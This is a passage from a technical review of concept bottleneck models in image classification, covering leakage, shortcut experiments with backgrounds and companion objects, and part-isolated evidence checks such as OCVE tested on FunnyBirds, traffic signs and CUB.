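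To test this, they left some labelled properties off the concept list and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts explained. In one set of computer-rendered scenes, the task was to identify an object's shape, and the omitted properties included the colours of the floor and walls. An ordinary network's internal values removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about these colours, and the concept model's scores removed 18.1%. The concept scores also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. On CUB, the ordinary network and the concept model both removed 3.8% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes, so the concept layer filtered out no more of this information than the ordinary network did.

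Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed target for its concept value, such as 3 for "true" and −3 for "false". A score that stays at its target can't carry any other information. At the strongest setting, the leakage about floor and wall colours fell to zero, but accuracy on the object's shape fell from 100% to 30%, which is close to guessing among four shapes. The listed concepts evidently contained very little information about shape, so the original model's perfect accuracy must have come almost entirely from information that its concept names didn't describe. Nobody could have learned this from the accuracy figure. On CUB, the penalty reduced accuracy much less, from 77.6% to 73.5%.

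### Swapping the readers

If two models both have a score called "black wing", and it means the same thing in each, the models should be able to swap concept detectors, the stages that produce such scores. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five models separately, then connected each model's detector to the other models' heads, the final stages that turn concepts into an answer. If a detector has learned to encode information in a way that only its own head can use, the two should fail when separated.

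On CUB, with full weight on the concept labels, the swap hardly mattered. Average accuracy was 70.7% with the original partners and 70.2% after swapping. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes and five classes, the researchers reduced λ, the weight on the concept labels during joint training:

| λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy after swapping | Concepts matching the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
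| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the classes and 50% on the concepts. At the lowest weight, the concept names were meaningless, although the model's own accuracy was still almost perfect. Training one detector with five heads at once made a private code harder to maintain and raised the swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 to 48.6%.

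The swap test cannot detect a shortcut that every model learns. If wings always appear against a blue background, all five detectors may use blue as evidence for "wing" and still be interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that full concept labels don't prevent this.

Comparing separately trained detectors can also reveal doubtful reports on individual pictures. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-dark bird, five detectors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The last score alone would not have shown a problem. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, and in general its answers were more often wrong when the detectors disagreed.

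### When the picture gets worse

Cameras produce noise, blur and dead pixels. A report that depends on visible parts should stay correct or become less certain when these appear. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three concept models under ten kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. The models were built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

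At the harshest level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images and 89–100% of CUB images, depending on the model. Accuracy on CUB fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. CLIP's internal description of the image changed less. Its cosine similarity to the original averaged about 0.72, where 1 means the direction is the same.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage appears mainly in the concept layer. Their comparison is somewhat unfair, because changes in rank and cosine similarity are on different scales. In one of their models, 2,048 concept scores are so close together that a tiny shift can change which one comes first. But users see the ranking, and the model still produces a normal-looking explanation for a ruined picture. A monitor tracking the overall size of that model's scores would have missed the problem, because the total changed by less than 0.1%.

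Keeping only the most stable concepts and retraining the final stage improved accuracy on moderately corrupted pictures by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. However, a stable score doesn't necessarily measure the concept it is named after. For example, a "wing" score that responds to a large area of sky might change very little when noise is added.

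### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary in most real tasks, because the concept list is almost always incomplete. For example, recognising a reptile requires knowing about its scales. If nobody labelled scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts will make mistakes that an ordinary network would avoid. A leaky model can offer the same partial explanation and be right more often, so there seems to be little reason to choose the strict one.

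The experiments make this a strong argument. With only 22 of CUB's concepts, a strict model reached 47.6% accuracy. Adding 500 unnamed values raised this to 73.3%, and the model still predicted the concepts almost as well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five concepts or values with the most weight for each species. The leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained separately. Correcting the leaky model's concepts by hand still improved its answers.

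This depended on an extra training term that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the unnamed information supplies what the concepts lack (sufficiency) and the information about each concept stays in the component that a correction changes (localisation).

The defence leaves a large problem for an evidence check. The gap in accuracy means that for at least a quarter of the pictures, the leaky model is right and the strict one is wrong. Those correct answers presumably depend on something unnamed. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its answers either. But even a strict model's wrong answers follow from its scores, so a person can at least see that the evidence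 was thin.

The same paper calls worries about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. That is reasonable in a debate about interpretability, but it doesn't help someone who added the check to catch shortcuts, because information about the sky could enter through the unnamed values even when every named concept is correct.

The claim about corrections has since needed qualification. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The final stage may have learned to combine a typical misreading with certain unnamed values, so correcting the misreading creates a combination that never occurred in training.

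They tested this on CUB with 50 concepts at a time, correcting the concepts one by one in random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all the concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model did worse at some point than with no correction. A further penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but a reviewer who fixes only two or three concepts can't be sure the answer has improved.

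A compromise would be to use the named concepts to rule out classes, and the unnamed information only to separate the classes that remain. If the part reader found wheels, the ontology would rule out "bird", and a leaky classifier could then distinguish between two similar bicycles. The concepts would serve as necessary but not sufficient evidence. This approach would still require part readers that report what is visible.

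### What a passed probe leaves open

A failed probe is more informative than a passed one. If a model still reports the same tail colour after a black patch covers the tail, it didn't need the tail to produce that report. If the report changes, the model used something in that area, but it may also have used the background or reacted to the patch itself.

Different probes can also give conflicting results for the same model. On the artificial shapes, the seven-layer model that Raman and colleagues tested got the worst possible result, 1.0, when they could change irrelevant pixels freely. It did well when they blacked out whole shapes. Hiding the relevant shape moved its score by 0.5, and hiding another shape moved it by only 0.05. A newer design that represents each concept by a list of numbers did better on the first test (0.72) but much worse on the second, where its score moved by 0.38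 for the relevant shape and 0.36 for another. Neither model was more local on both tests, so a claim that a model "passed a locality test" means little without a description of how the testers changed the picture.

The results on CUB are similarly puzzling, because its concept models pass the swap test but fail the masking test. Both results make sense if the models recognise the species first and then report its usual tail. CUB encourages this by giving every bird of a species the same concept labels. The models' reports would then agree with each other and with the labels even when the tail is out of view. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) therefore warns against concluding from such datasets that concept models cannot learn to use the right pixels. Datasets that label the concepts in each picture separately would be a fairer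 test.

Masking a part also requires knowing where it is. Annotators can mark its position in a test set, but a deployed system checking its own reports would have to get the position from a detector. The DelftBikes results suggest that the detector would sometimes give a position for a saddle that isn't there.

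## Experiments with misleading backgrounds and planted shortcuts

Researchers can test most directly whether a model resists a shortcut by planting one. They pair a background or a companion object with a class in the training data, break that pairing in the test data, and measure how many answers the model gets wrong. Because they chose the shortcut, they don't have to infer what the model might be using from saliency maps or black patches.

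A design can do well against a shortcut in two ways. It can rely on the shortcut less, and so make fewer mistakes when the shortcut points to the wrong class, or it can detect that a particular output relied on the shortcut and reject it. An evidence check is meant to do the second, but the main image experiments measured only the first.

### Birds in the wrong place

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of the CUB photographs and pasting it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. In the training data, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen type of scene. Every black-billed cuckoo, for example, was on a forest path. For the test, they shuffled which species went with which type of scene, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. A model that used only the scene would get almost every test picture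 wrong.

| Model | Error on original photographs | Error on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The ordinary network went from the lowest error to the highest. Some of the increase in each row may come from the pasting itself, since a cut-out bird in a coffee shop makes an odd picture that could raise error even in a model that ignores the background. But all four models classified the same pictures, so the gap of 13 to 15 points between the ordinary network and the bottlenecks is good evidence that the bottlenecks relied less on the background, although they still misidentified about half of the birds.

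Koh and colleagues attribute the gap to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many types of background, which weakens the link between the concept and any one type.

This makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. CUB's concept labels are assigned by species, and each species had its own type of scene, so the scene still determined all 112 concepts exactly during training. A network could predict black wings, for example, by learning which scenes go with them. The bottlenecks got about eight concepts wrong per bird, compared with about four on the original photographs, which suggests that this happened to some extent.

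Concept scores can depend on the wrong part of a picture even when nobody plants a shortcut. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of concept model trained on labelled concepts. They measured how much of the influence on a concept's score came from the region annotators had marked for it. The match between the influential regions and the marked ones was consistently weak, including in models that predicted both concepts and classes accurately.

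Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds a toy experiment and stress that the result depends on which concepts are chosen and what changes between training and test. They would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help. For example, a concept found in only one species would be as closely tied to a single type of scene as the species itself. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) supports this caution. It tested geometric and semantic changes to images and found that concept bottlenecks changed where the sensitivity appeared but did not consistently make models more robust.

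### Swapping backgrounds without planting anything

TravelingBirds uses rigged training data, but Sitawarin and colleagues trained their part-based models, which classify an object from masks of its parts, on ordinary photographs. Any link between objects and backgrounds in training therefore occurred naturally in the photographs. For the test, they pasted each object onto a background from a picture of another class.

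ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 58.6% of these pictures correctly. Both part-based models, the one with shrunken masks and the one with five numbers per part, reached 65.1%. On unaltered pictures the part-based models were only about one percentage point better, so better general accuracy doesn't fully explain the 6.5-point gap. The gap was statistically significant across ten training runs of each model. However, the researchers used the training settings that performed best on each benchmark, which isn't possible for someone who doesn't know which backgrounds will mislead the model.

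The part labels may matter more than the two-stage design. In a separate comparison of models trained to withstand attacks, tested on unaltered pictures, the design alone raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Training the segmenter on part labels added more than 8 points on top of that. If the same holds for swapped backgrounds, the benefit comes mostly from people marking where the parts are, and a part-based model without those labels would offer little protection.

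The background test measured only accuracy. The part-based models got about a third of their answers wrong, and nothing in their output distinguished the wrong answers from the correct ones.

### A verifier that sees only a few concepts

Neural Concept Verifier, the system that Turan and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, does have a way to reject an input. It applies the game between a helpful prover, a hostile prover and a verifier to concepts instead of pixels:

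1. A concept extractor turns the image into a list of concept values. Turan and colleagues use an extractor that is already trained and leave it unchanged. For computer-rendered scenes, it describes each object separately, using concepts it discovered without labels. For photographs, it scores how well the image matches each entry in a fixed vocabulary taken from picture captions.
2. Each prover selects a small set of these concepts, 12 for a rendered scene or 32 for a photograph.
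3. The verifier receives one of the two selections and nothing else. It outputs a class or rejects the input.

In each round of training, the provers improve their selections first. The verifier then adjusts to reduce a weighted sum of its errors on the two kinds of selection. Once the system is in use, only the helpful prover runs.

The verifier is nonlinear, whereas most concept models end with a weighted sum of concept scores. A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "a cube or a sphere, but not both", because a higher cube score always pushes the total in the same direction. The verifier can learn such rules, but its decisions are harder to interpret. The short list of selected concepts is meant to make up for that.

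Selecting concepts worked much better than selecting pixels. On ImageNet, the verifier identified the right class from the helpful prover's selection for 67.0% of images, compared with 35.1% for a version that selected pixels. An ordinary network that used the whole image reached 76.0%.

For the shortcut experiments, Turan and colleagues used CLEVR-Hans, a set of rendered scenes in which each class is defined by a combination of objects, such as a small cube with a small metal sphere. The training scenes also contain planted cues. For example, grey cubes are associated with one class, although the colour isn't part of its definition. This association is absent from the test scenes. The researchers also added different amounts of clean data, without the planted cue, to the training scenes. They compared the system with two concept models that used the same extractor, one with a weighted sum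 as its final stage and the other with a nonlinear final stage. The table shows accuracy on the clean test scenes.

| Clean training data | Linear, 3 classes | Nonlinear, 3 classes | Verifier, 3 classes | Linear, 7 classes | Nonlinear, 7 classes | Verifier, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 1% | 91.0% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 85.4% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
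| 5% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 86.4% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 87.2% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

For three classes with no clean data, the nonlinear concept model had slightly higher test accuracy than Turan and colleagues' system, though the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. This contradicts their statement that their system had the highest test accuracy in every setting. Without clean data, the verifier also scored 5.2 points lower on the test scenes than on scenes with the planted cue, while the nonlinear model scored 3.7 points lower. The game between provers therefore gave no clear protection against the cue in this case.

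With 105 clean scenes, the verifier's accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the three-class task, while the nonlinear model's stayed about the same. This fits the theory of the game, because the hostile prover can exploit grey cubes only when they appear in scenes from another class. A few clean scenes make this possible, so the verifier has to stop relying on grey cubes. The verifier's advantage was less clear on seven classes, where the same 1% of clean data raised its accuracy by 2.5 points and the nonlinear model's by 2.0.

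The planted cue was also fairly weak. Even the linear model lost only about 5 points when the cue disappeared, far less than the ordinary network seems to have lost on TravelingBirds. The verifier can reject an input, but the experiment measured only accuracy, which counts a rejection as a mistake. Without clean data, the verifier failed on 5.8% of three-class test scenes. Those failures could all be rejections, which would be an excellent result for an evidence check, or they could all be confident wrong answers.

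### When the shortcut is on the concept list

In all these experiments, the concepts were supposed to leave out the shortcut, but a concept list can also contain the shortcut by name. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) tested this with MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by which objects appear together. The task was to recognise aeroplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards. Most of the beds in the training photographs had cats on or near them, while the beds in the test photographs appeared with dogs.

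The researchers compared two final stages, each limited to about ten concepts per class. One was the usual weighted sum. The other added up a separate curve for each concept, so that a concept's score could start to affect the result at some threshold and its effect could then level off. They extracted the curves from a model made of many small decision trees. The general concept list included "cat", which the weighted-sum model used as evidence for "bed".

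The linear model recognised 78% of the beds with dogs, and the model with curves recognised 87%. Bénard and colleagues then set the contribution of "cat" to zero without retraining. The linear model's accuracy on beds fell to 0%, while its accuracy on the other four classes stayed the same or rose. For the model with curves, accuracy on beds fell only to 82%.

The paper concludes that the linear model relied completely on the shortcut. That goes too far, because the model recognised most of the beds in pictures with no cat. A likely explanation is that its "cat" score was also fairly high for dogs, since the score measures how well a picture matches the word. Removing a concept also upsets the balance between classes. As an invented example, suppose "cat" adds 3 points to the total for "bed" and "pillow" adds 2, while the closest rival has 4. Without "cat", the total for "bed" falls from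 5 to 2 and "bed" loses, even though the evidence from the pillow is intact.

A second experiment by Bénard and colleagues shows the same imbalance. It used Waterbirds, a simpler two-class dataset related to TravelingBirds, in which most training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. When they removed background concepts such as "lake" and "tree" from the model with curves, its accuracy rose from 58% to 98% for landbirds on water but fell from 89% to 36% for waterbirds on water. The model was answering "landbird" much more often, not recognising birds better. They acknowledge that removal without retraining left it badly calibrated.

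The collapse on beds was also an extreme case. Averaged over six versions of the test with different objects and companions, removal reduced the linear model's accuracy across all five classes from 85.0% to 78.1%, and the other model's from 84.8% to 83.1%. When the training pictures showed tables with dogs and the test showed tables with cats, the two models lost almost the same amount of accuracy. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which reported the original form of the experiment, found that removing the companion's concept made little difference to beds, with accuracy going from 68% to 70% in the version where the companion changed from cats to dogs. That experiment used a different image network. The number of concepts per class may matter too, because a model that spreads its weight over many concepts loses less when one is removed.

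Even so, the test shows that a readable list of concepts doesn't guarantee that the concepts are good evidence. A person can see "cat" among the evidence for "bed" and object to it, which is impossible with an ordinary network. An automatic check might miss the mistake if someone built the ontology from the training data, because "cat" could end up in the row for "bed", and a picture of a bed could then pass because of the cat. The entries therefore have to come from knowledge of what makes something a bed.

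### Removing the shortcut and retraining

One repair is to delete the spurious concepts and retrain the final stage. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to mark the spurious concepts in models trained on Waterbirds. For a concept model built on CLIP, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 25.8% at the start. Deleting the marked concepts reduced it to 13.9%, and ordinary retraining afterwards raised it only to 33.2%.

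Retraining on the same biased pictures can bring the shortcut back through a different concept. Before the repair, the five most important concepts for "landbird" included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, both were gone, but "bamboo" had appeared.

Enouen and Galhotra's own method uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first scores every training picture for those concepts. It then shuffles the class labels to make a second dataset in which the concepts and the classes are unrelated, and trains a small classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If η is the estimated probability that a picture's combination of scores and label comes from the shuffled set, the picture gets the weight

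η / (1 − η)

A combination that is twice as common in the real data as in the shuffled data has η = 1/3 and a weight of 0.5. One that is a quarter as common has η = 0.8 and a weight of 4. Retraining therefore gives less weight to waterbirds on beaches and more to waterbirds in forests. The method also blends images of the unwanted concepts into pictures with low weights.

This raised accuracy on the worst combination to 51.9%, twice the original figure. The results varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting alone did about as well. The model still got almost half of the examples in the worst combination wrong, even though people had specified which concepts the model should ignore.

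A model can still use a shortcut when its concept list is clean and its ontology is correct. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reach high accuracy with poor concepts even when the rule from concepts to classes is correct and fixed in advance. Suppose the rule is that a bird must have a beak and a wing, and training rewards only the final label. A network could learn to report both parts whenever an image contains sky, which would satisfy the rule and get the training labels right without detecting either part. Labels for the individual parts make this harder, but as TravelingBirds shows, they don't rule it out if those labels also correlate with the background.

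### Catching an output that relied on a shortcut

An evidence check can catch errors caused by a shortcut even if the classifier still relies on that shortcut as much as before. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 60 out of 100 pictures with misleading backgrounds wrong. A model that relies less on the background might get 50 wrong, but users would have no way to tell which 50. Now suppose an evidence check leaves the first classifier unchanged but rejects 45 of its wrong answers and 5 of its right ones. Coverage falls to 50%, but users see 15 wrong answers instead of 60. The certified risk is therefore 15 out of 50, or 30%.

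Some methods detect shortcuts without rejecting outputs. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that looks for sounds that recur in the moments that matter most to a classifier's output. The researchers planted five spurious sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned to use four of them. The method clearly identified three of the four and reported the other, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. A developer can use the method to find out that a classifier needs repair, but it doesn't show a user whether the classifier's latest answer depended on the wind.

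To test a check on individual outputs, researchers need to know which outputs relied on the shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), which studies language models that receive a hint about the answer, counts an output as shortcut reasoning if it passes evaluation with the hint but fails without it. The same test would work for pasted birds. If a model correctly identifies a cuckoo on a forest path but gives another answer when the same cuckoo is in a coffee shop, the first answer relied on the path. An accuracy figure would count that answer as correct. The definition doesn't cover answers that are wrong because of a misleading scene. To find those, researchers would look for birds that the model gets wrong in the original scene but right once they replace it. A study could then report what share of both kinds of answer an evidence check rejects, and how many sound answers it also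 rejects.

On TravelingBirds, the outcome would depend heavily on how the part reader was trained. Suppose the classifier mistakes a robin for a crow because of the background. If the part reader really detects the red breast, the check would reject "crow". But a part reader trained on the same pasted pictures may have learned to associate that background with black feathers. It would then report a black breast, and the check would accept the wrong label. Training the part reader on different pictures, with backgrounds unrelated to the species, would make this kind of shared mistake much less likely.

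## Experiments with familiar parts in new combinations

Even when the background contains no clues, a part reader can infer a bird's wing from the beak that usually comes with it, rather than from the wing itself. These guesses are correct for species in the training data but fail when a bird combines familiar parts in a new way.

Ngo and colleagues tested the evidence check on birds with familiar parts in new combinations, counting how often it certified the wrong class. One bird belonged to class 24, which was absent from the training data and differs from class 10, a familiar class, only in its wing. A concept bottleneck predicted the wing that usually appeared with this bird's beak in training. Its predictions therefore matched the ontology's row for class 10, and the decoder certified that class.

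When a model infers one part from the others and gets it wrong, the error is more dangerous than a random misreading because it turns an unfamiliar combination into a familiar one. Ngo and colleagues call this cross-concept shortcutting.

How badly a model fails can depend on how new the combination is. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models on images described by a few properties, such as shape, size and colour. Accuracy generally fell as the test combinations shared fewer properties with the closest training example. A model that had merged shape and size into one feature could still succeed if that pair of values had occurred in training, so a test with only slightly new combinations can miss the problem. On FunnyBirds, however, new classes that differed from a familiar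 one in only one part were enough to expose it, and 79–94% of the concept bottleneck's certificates for those classes were wrong.

### Reading each part from its own crop

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings, and randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as classes. They also removed parts from some training images so that a bird with a missing part, such as a tail, would not be unfamiliar to the model.

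Ngo and colleagues trained models on 40 of these classes and tested them on the other 10, repeating this with three random selections. Every part variant in the new classes also occurred in some training class. The decoder had the rows for all 50 classes but no information about which were new.

Their own design, OCVE (ontology-coded verifiable explanations), has three stages:

1. A localizer marks the pixels that belong to each of the five parts, without identifying the variant.
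2. For each part that the localizer finds, the system cuts out a small crop and turns every pixel outside the part grey. A separate reader for that part receives only this crop and outputs a variant. The part counts as unseen if the localizer doesn't find it or the reader's confidence is too low.
3. The decoder certifies a class if only that class fits the reports, and otherwise abstains.

The wing reader never receives the beak, so it can't use the beak to infer the wing. But the localizer processes the whole image, and the outline it draws could contain information about other parts. Ngo and colleagues checked for this by training a network to predict the other parts from one part's outline. The network did no better than guessing from how often parts occur together.

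They compared OCVE with five other designs that used the same ontology and decoder:

- The joint concept bottleneck reads all five parts with one network that receives the full image. ("Joint" refers only to the shared network here. Unlike the joint model of Koh and colleagues, it doesn't train on class labels.)
- The full-image readers are five separate networks, one per part, each of which receives the full image.
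- The pooled-features model processes the full image with one network, then averages the network's internal features within each part's outline.
- The concept embedding model represents each part variant by a list of numbers.
- The prototype model compares places in the image with a learned template for each variant.

The table shows certified risk on the new classes, with coverage in brackets.

| Design | Original training | Retrained on visible parts |
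|---|---|---|
| Joint concept bottleneck | 93.3% (46%) | 60.1% (36%) |
| Concept embedding model | 94.2% (46%) | 71.7% (37%) |
| Prototype model | 79.4% (29%) | 39.7% (34%) |
| Full-image readers | 33.0% (32%) | 5.6% (49%) |
| Pooled features | 13.8% (37%) | – |
| OCVE | 0.4% (52%) | 0.5% (52%) |

In the original runs, only 14 of OCVE's 3,274 certificates were wrong. Its coverage was 52%, partly because some birds had missing parts. On complete birds, it certified 74% of images, while perfect readers would have certified 94%.

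Ordinary accuracy barely shows these differences. When the models only had to choose among the ten new classes, the full-image readers were right for 81.2% of images and OCVE for 80.9%. The full-image readers' certificates were far less reliable because the decoder also had the 40 familiar classes to choose from. In a rerun of the joint bottleneck, 99.8% of the wrong certificates were for a familiar class. Confidence did not identify the reliable predictions either, since the joint bottleneck was wrong on all of its most confident 10%.

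### A fairer comparison

The original results overstate the benefit of isolated crops. About 41% of the FunnyBirds training images lack at least one part, so the usual class-wide labels reward a model for naming tails that are missing from the image. But OCVE and the pooled-features model learned only from parts the localizer had found.

Ngo and colleagues therefore retrained the other four designs on visible parts only, and used the localizer to mark missing parts as unseen. For the full-image readers, certified risk was 27.6% in a rerun with the usual labels, 13.0% once the localizer marked the missing parts, and 5.6% with the new labels as well. The 5.6% is still 11 times OCVE's risk, but most of the original gap came from the labels and the handling of missing parts.

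The joint bottleneck was harder to repair. Even after this retraining, 60% of its certificates were wrong. Randomly erasing parts during training left its risk at 93%, and swapping in parts from other classes reduced it only to 71%. Training for six times as long didn't help.

Ngo and colleagues chose the retrained comparison post hoc, that is, after seeing earlier results. Researchers can pick post hoc analyses that favour their own method, but this is less of a worry here because the comparison made the competing designs look better.

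### Measuring the shortcut

A wrong wing report doesn't prove that the model inferred the wing from the beak. To test for this, Ngo and colleagues hid the beak and measured whether the mistake became rarer. For a reported part j and another part i, they define

λ(j ← i) = P(r = u) − P(r = u | i is hidden)

Here r is the reported variant of part j, and u is the variant of j that most often accompanies this bird's variant of part i in the training classes. The calculation uses only images where both parts are visible and the true variant of j is not u, so a report of u is always wrong.

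Suppose a bird has a beak that usually appears with wing 3 in training, but the bird has a different wing. If a model predicts wing 3 in 14% of such images, and in 9% once the beak is hidden, λ is the difference, 0.05. A λ of zero means hiding the beak had no effect on how often the model predicts wing 3.

Averaged over all pairs of parts, λ was 0.055 for the joint bottleneck, 0.036 for the prototype model and −0.004 for OCVE. The joint bottleneck reported the usual companion in 12–16% of these cases, and hiding one part removed about two fifths of those reports. The other visible parts can point to the same familiar class, so some of the remaining reports may also be shortcuts, and λ probably understates the problem.

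The joint bottleneck read 94–99% of parts correctly on familiar classes, but on new classes its accuracy fell to 81% for wings and 26% for tails. OCVE's readers stayed above 98% for every part.

The average λ can also hide a single strong shortcut. For the retrained full-image readers, it was only 0.004–0.008, but λ for inferring the tail from the wing was 0.06–0.10. Tails accounted for two thirds of these readers' mistakes. This fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it. Saliency maps peaked on the correct part for 86% of correct readings and 30% of incorrect ones, though a scattered map may only mean the reader was uncertain. When the researchers greyed out everything outside a window around each part, without retraining the readers, certified risk fell only to 4.5%. They conclude that they haven't established why training on full images produces these errors.

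### How much isolation is enough

OCVE's strict masking was unnecessary. Ngo and colleagues replaced the masked crops with ordinary square crops up to three times the part's size. The largest crops contained 2.7 other parts on average, but certified risk stayed between 0.7% and 1.0%. Moving the largest crops off centre raised the risk only to 1.2%.

A local crop therefore works even when other parts are in view, possibly because a reader trained on crops centred on the wing learns what wings look like. To test this idea post hoc, the researchers greyed out the tail, which appeared in 99% of the largest wing crops. The share of wing reports that matched the wing usually paired with that tail changed by 0.1 percentage points for the wing reader and 4.0 points for the joint bottleneck.

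Using a separate network for each part mattered little, since one network that read the five crops one at a time had a risk of 0.9%. Magnification wasn't the explanation either, because readers that received the part at its original size, with the rest of the image grey, also had a risk of 0.9%.

Averaging features within a part's outline was less effective, because the network has already mixed information from across the image by then. With three larger networks, this approach's risk fell from 13.8% to between 4.6% and 6.6%, while OCVE's stayed near 0.5% and the joint bottleneck's stayed near or above 90%.

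### Excluding rivals

OCVE's results depend on the decoder as well as the readers. Ngo and colleagues kept OCVE's part reports but replaced the decoder with a simpler rule, which accepted the best-fitting class if at least two reported parts agreed with it. Certified risk rose from 0.5% to 15.4%, with coverage of 79%. The overlap score in the bicycle example has the same weakness, because it also counts agreement without checking whether another class fits equally well.

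Most of the errors came from birds with few readable parts. More than half of the certificates with two agreeing parts were wrong, compared with almost none of those with five. Accepting only the certificates with the most agreement, at the same coverage as OCVE, still left a risk of 3.7%.

Another test hid one part whose removal left at least two classes possible, so any single answer had to be a guess. OCVE still certified a class for 2.3% of these images, compared with 60% for the joint bottleneck and 31% for the retrained full-image readers. The readers' rate is much worse than one would expect from their overall risk of 5.6%.

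OCVE needs a correct ontology to exclude rival classes, so deliberate errors in the FunnyBirds table raised its risk quickly, to 11.2% with 10% of the entries wrong and 24% with 20% wrong. Each class has five entries, so an error rate of 5% leaves about 23% of classes with at least one mistake. When the visible parts fit two classes, the decoder should abstain. But if a mistaken entry excludes the true class, only the wrong one remains, and the decoder certifies it.

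### No gain on familiar classes

These results all concern new classes, for which the ontology supplies information missing from the training data. On familiar classes, an ordinary network can learn which parts go together without being given a table, and Ngo and colleagues found no benefit from adding one.

An early experiment, which degraded pictures of familiar classes with noise, blur or reduced contrast, had suggested otherwise. But it gave OCVE the true outline of each part, which the degradation couldn't affect. With these outlines, OCVE made no errors among the certificates that at least two reports supported against every rival, while an ordinary classifier was wrong for 21.2% of images at the same coverage. With outlines from a trained localizer, OCVE's risk was 19.7%, compared with 2.3% for the ordinary classifier. After both systems had trained on similarly degraded pictures,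 the risks were 0.0% for OCVE and 0.1% for the classifier. OCVE was also less accurate on clean pictures, at 67.1% against 73.5%.

Supplying true outlines only at test time raised OCVE's risk on the new classes to 4.9%, because its readers had trained on the localizer's rougher outlines and misread small parts in the more accurate ones. Results obtained with hand-marked parts are therefore a poor guide to how well a system will perform when it has to find the parts itself.

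### Real traffic signs

FunnyBirds is synthetic, and its ontology is correct by construction. Photographs of traffic signs were a much harder test. Ngo and colleagues described each sign by its shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text. This gave 244 combinations, and they held out 49 of them from training.

For this task, OCVE used two readers. One received the sign with its centre covered and reported the shape and colours. The other received only the centre, in greyscale, and reported the pictogram and text. On new combinations, 67% of OCVE's certificates were wrong, compared with 99.8% for the joint bottleneck. On familiar combinations, every model certified at least 94% of signs with a risk of about 1%, so testing only on those would not have revealed the high error rates on new ones.

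Most of the wrong certificates involved the pictogram, partly because it was imperfectly isolated. The square window for the centre included the slanted edges of triangular signs. When OCVE misread the pictogram on an upward-pointing triangle, 93.5% of its wrong answers were pictograms that occurred with that sign's frame in training. For circular signs, the figure was 16.1%. The researchers then switched to a round window that excluded the border, which lowered the overall risk to 47%. A different network architecture brought it down to 44%.

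The readers also needed more examples. With the original window, they misread 26% of pictograms that had more than 259 training examples and 67–77% of rarer ones. Isolating the pictogram stops a reader from inferring it from the frame, but the reader must still learn to recognise it.

### Photographs of birds

For the CUB bird photographs, each species has a percentage for each attribute, based on what annotators reported, so a single report can't strictly exclude a species. Ngo and colleagues used a stability rule instead. Separate readers covered the head, wings, body, tail and legs, and the system certified a species if at least two regions were visible and ignoring any one of them left the answer unchanged.

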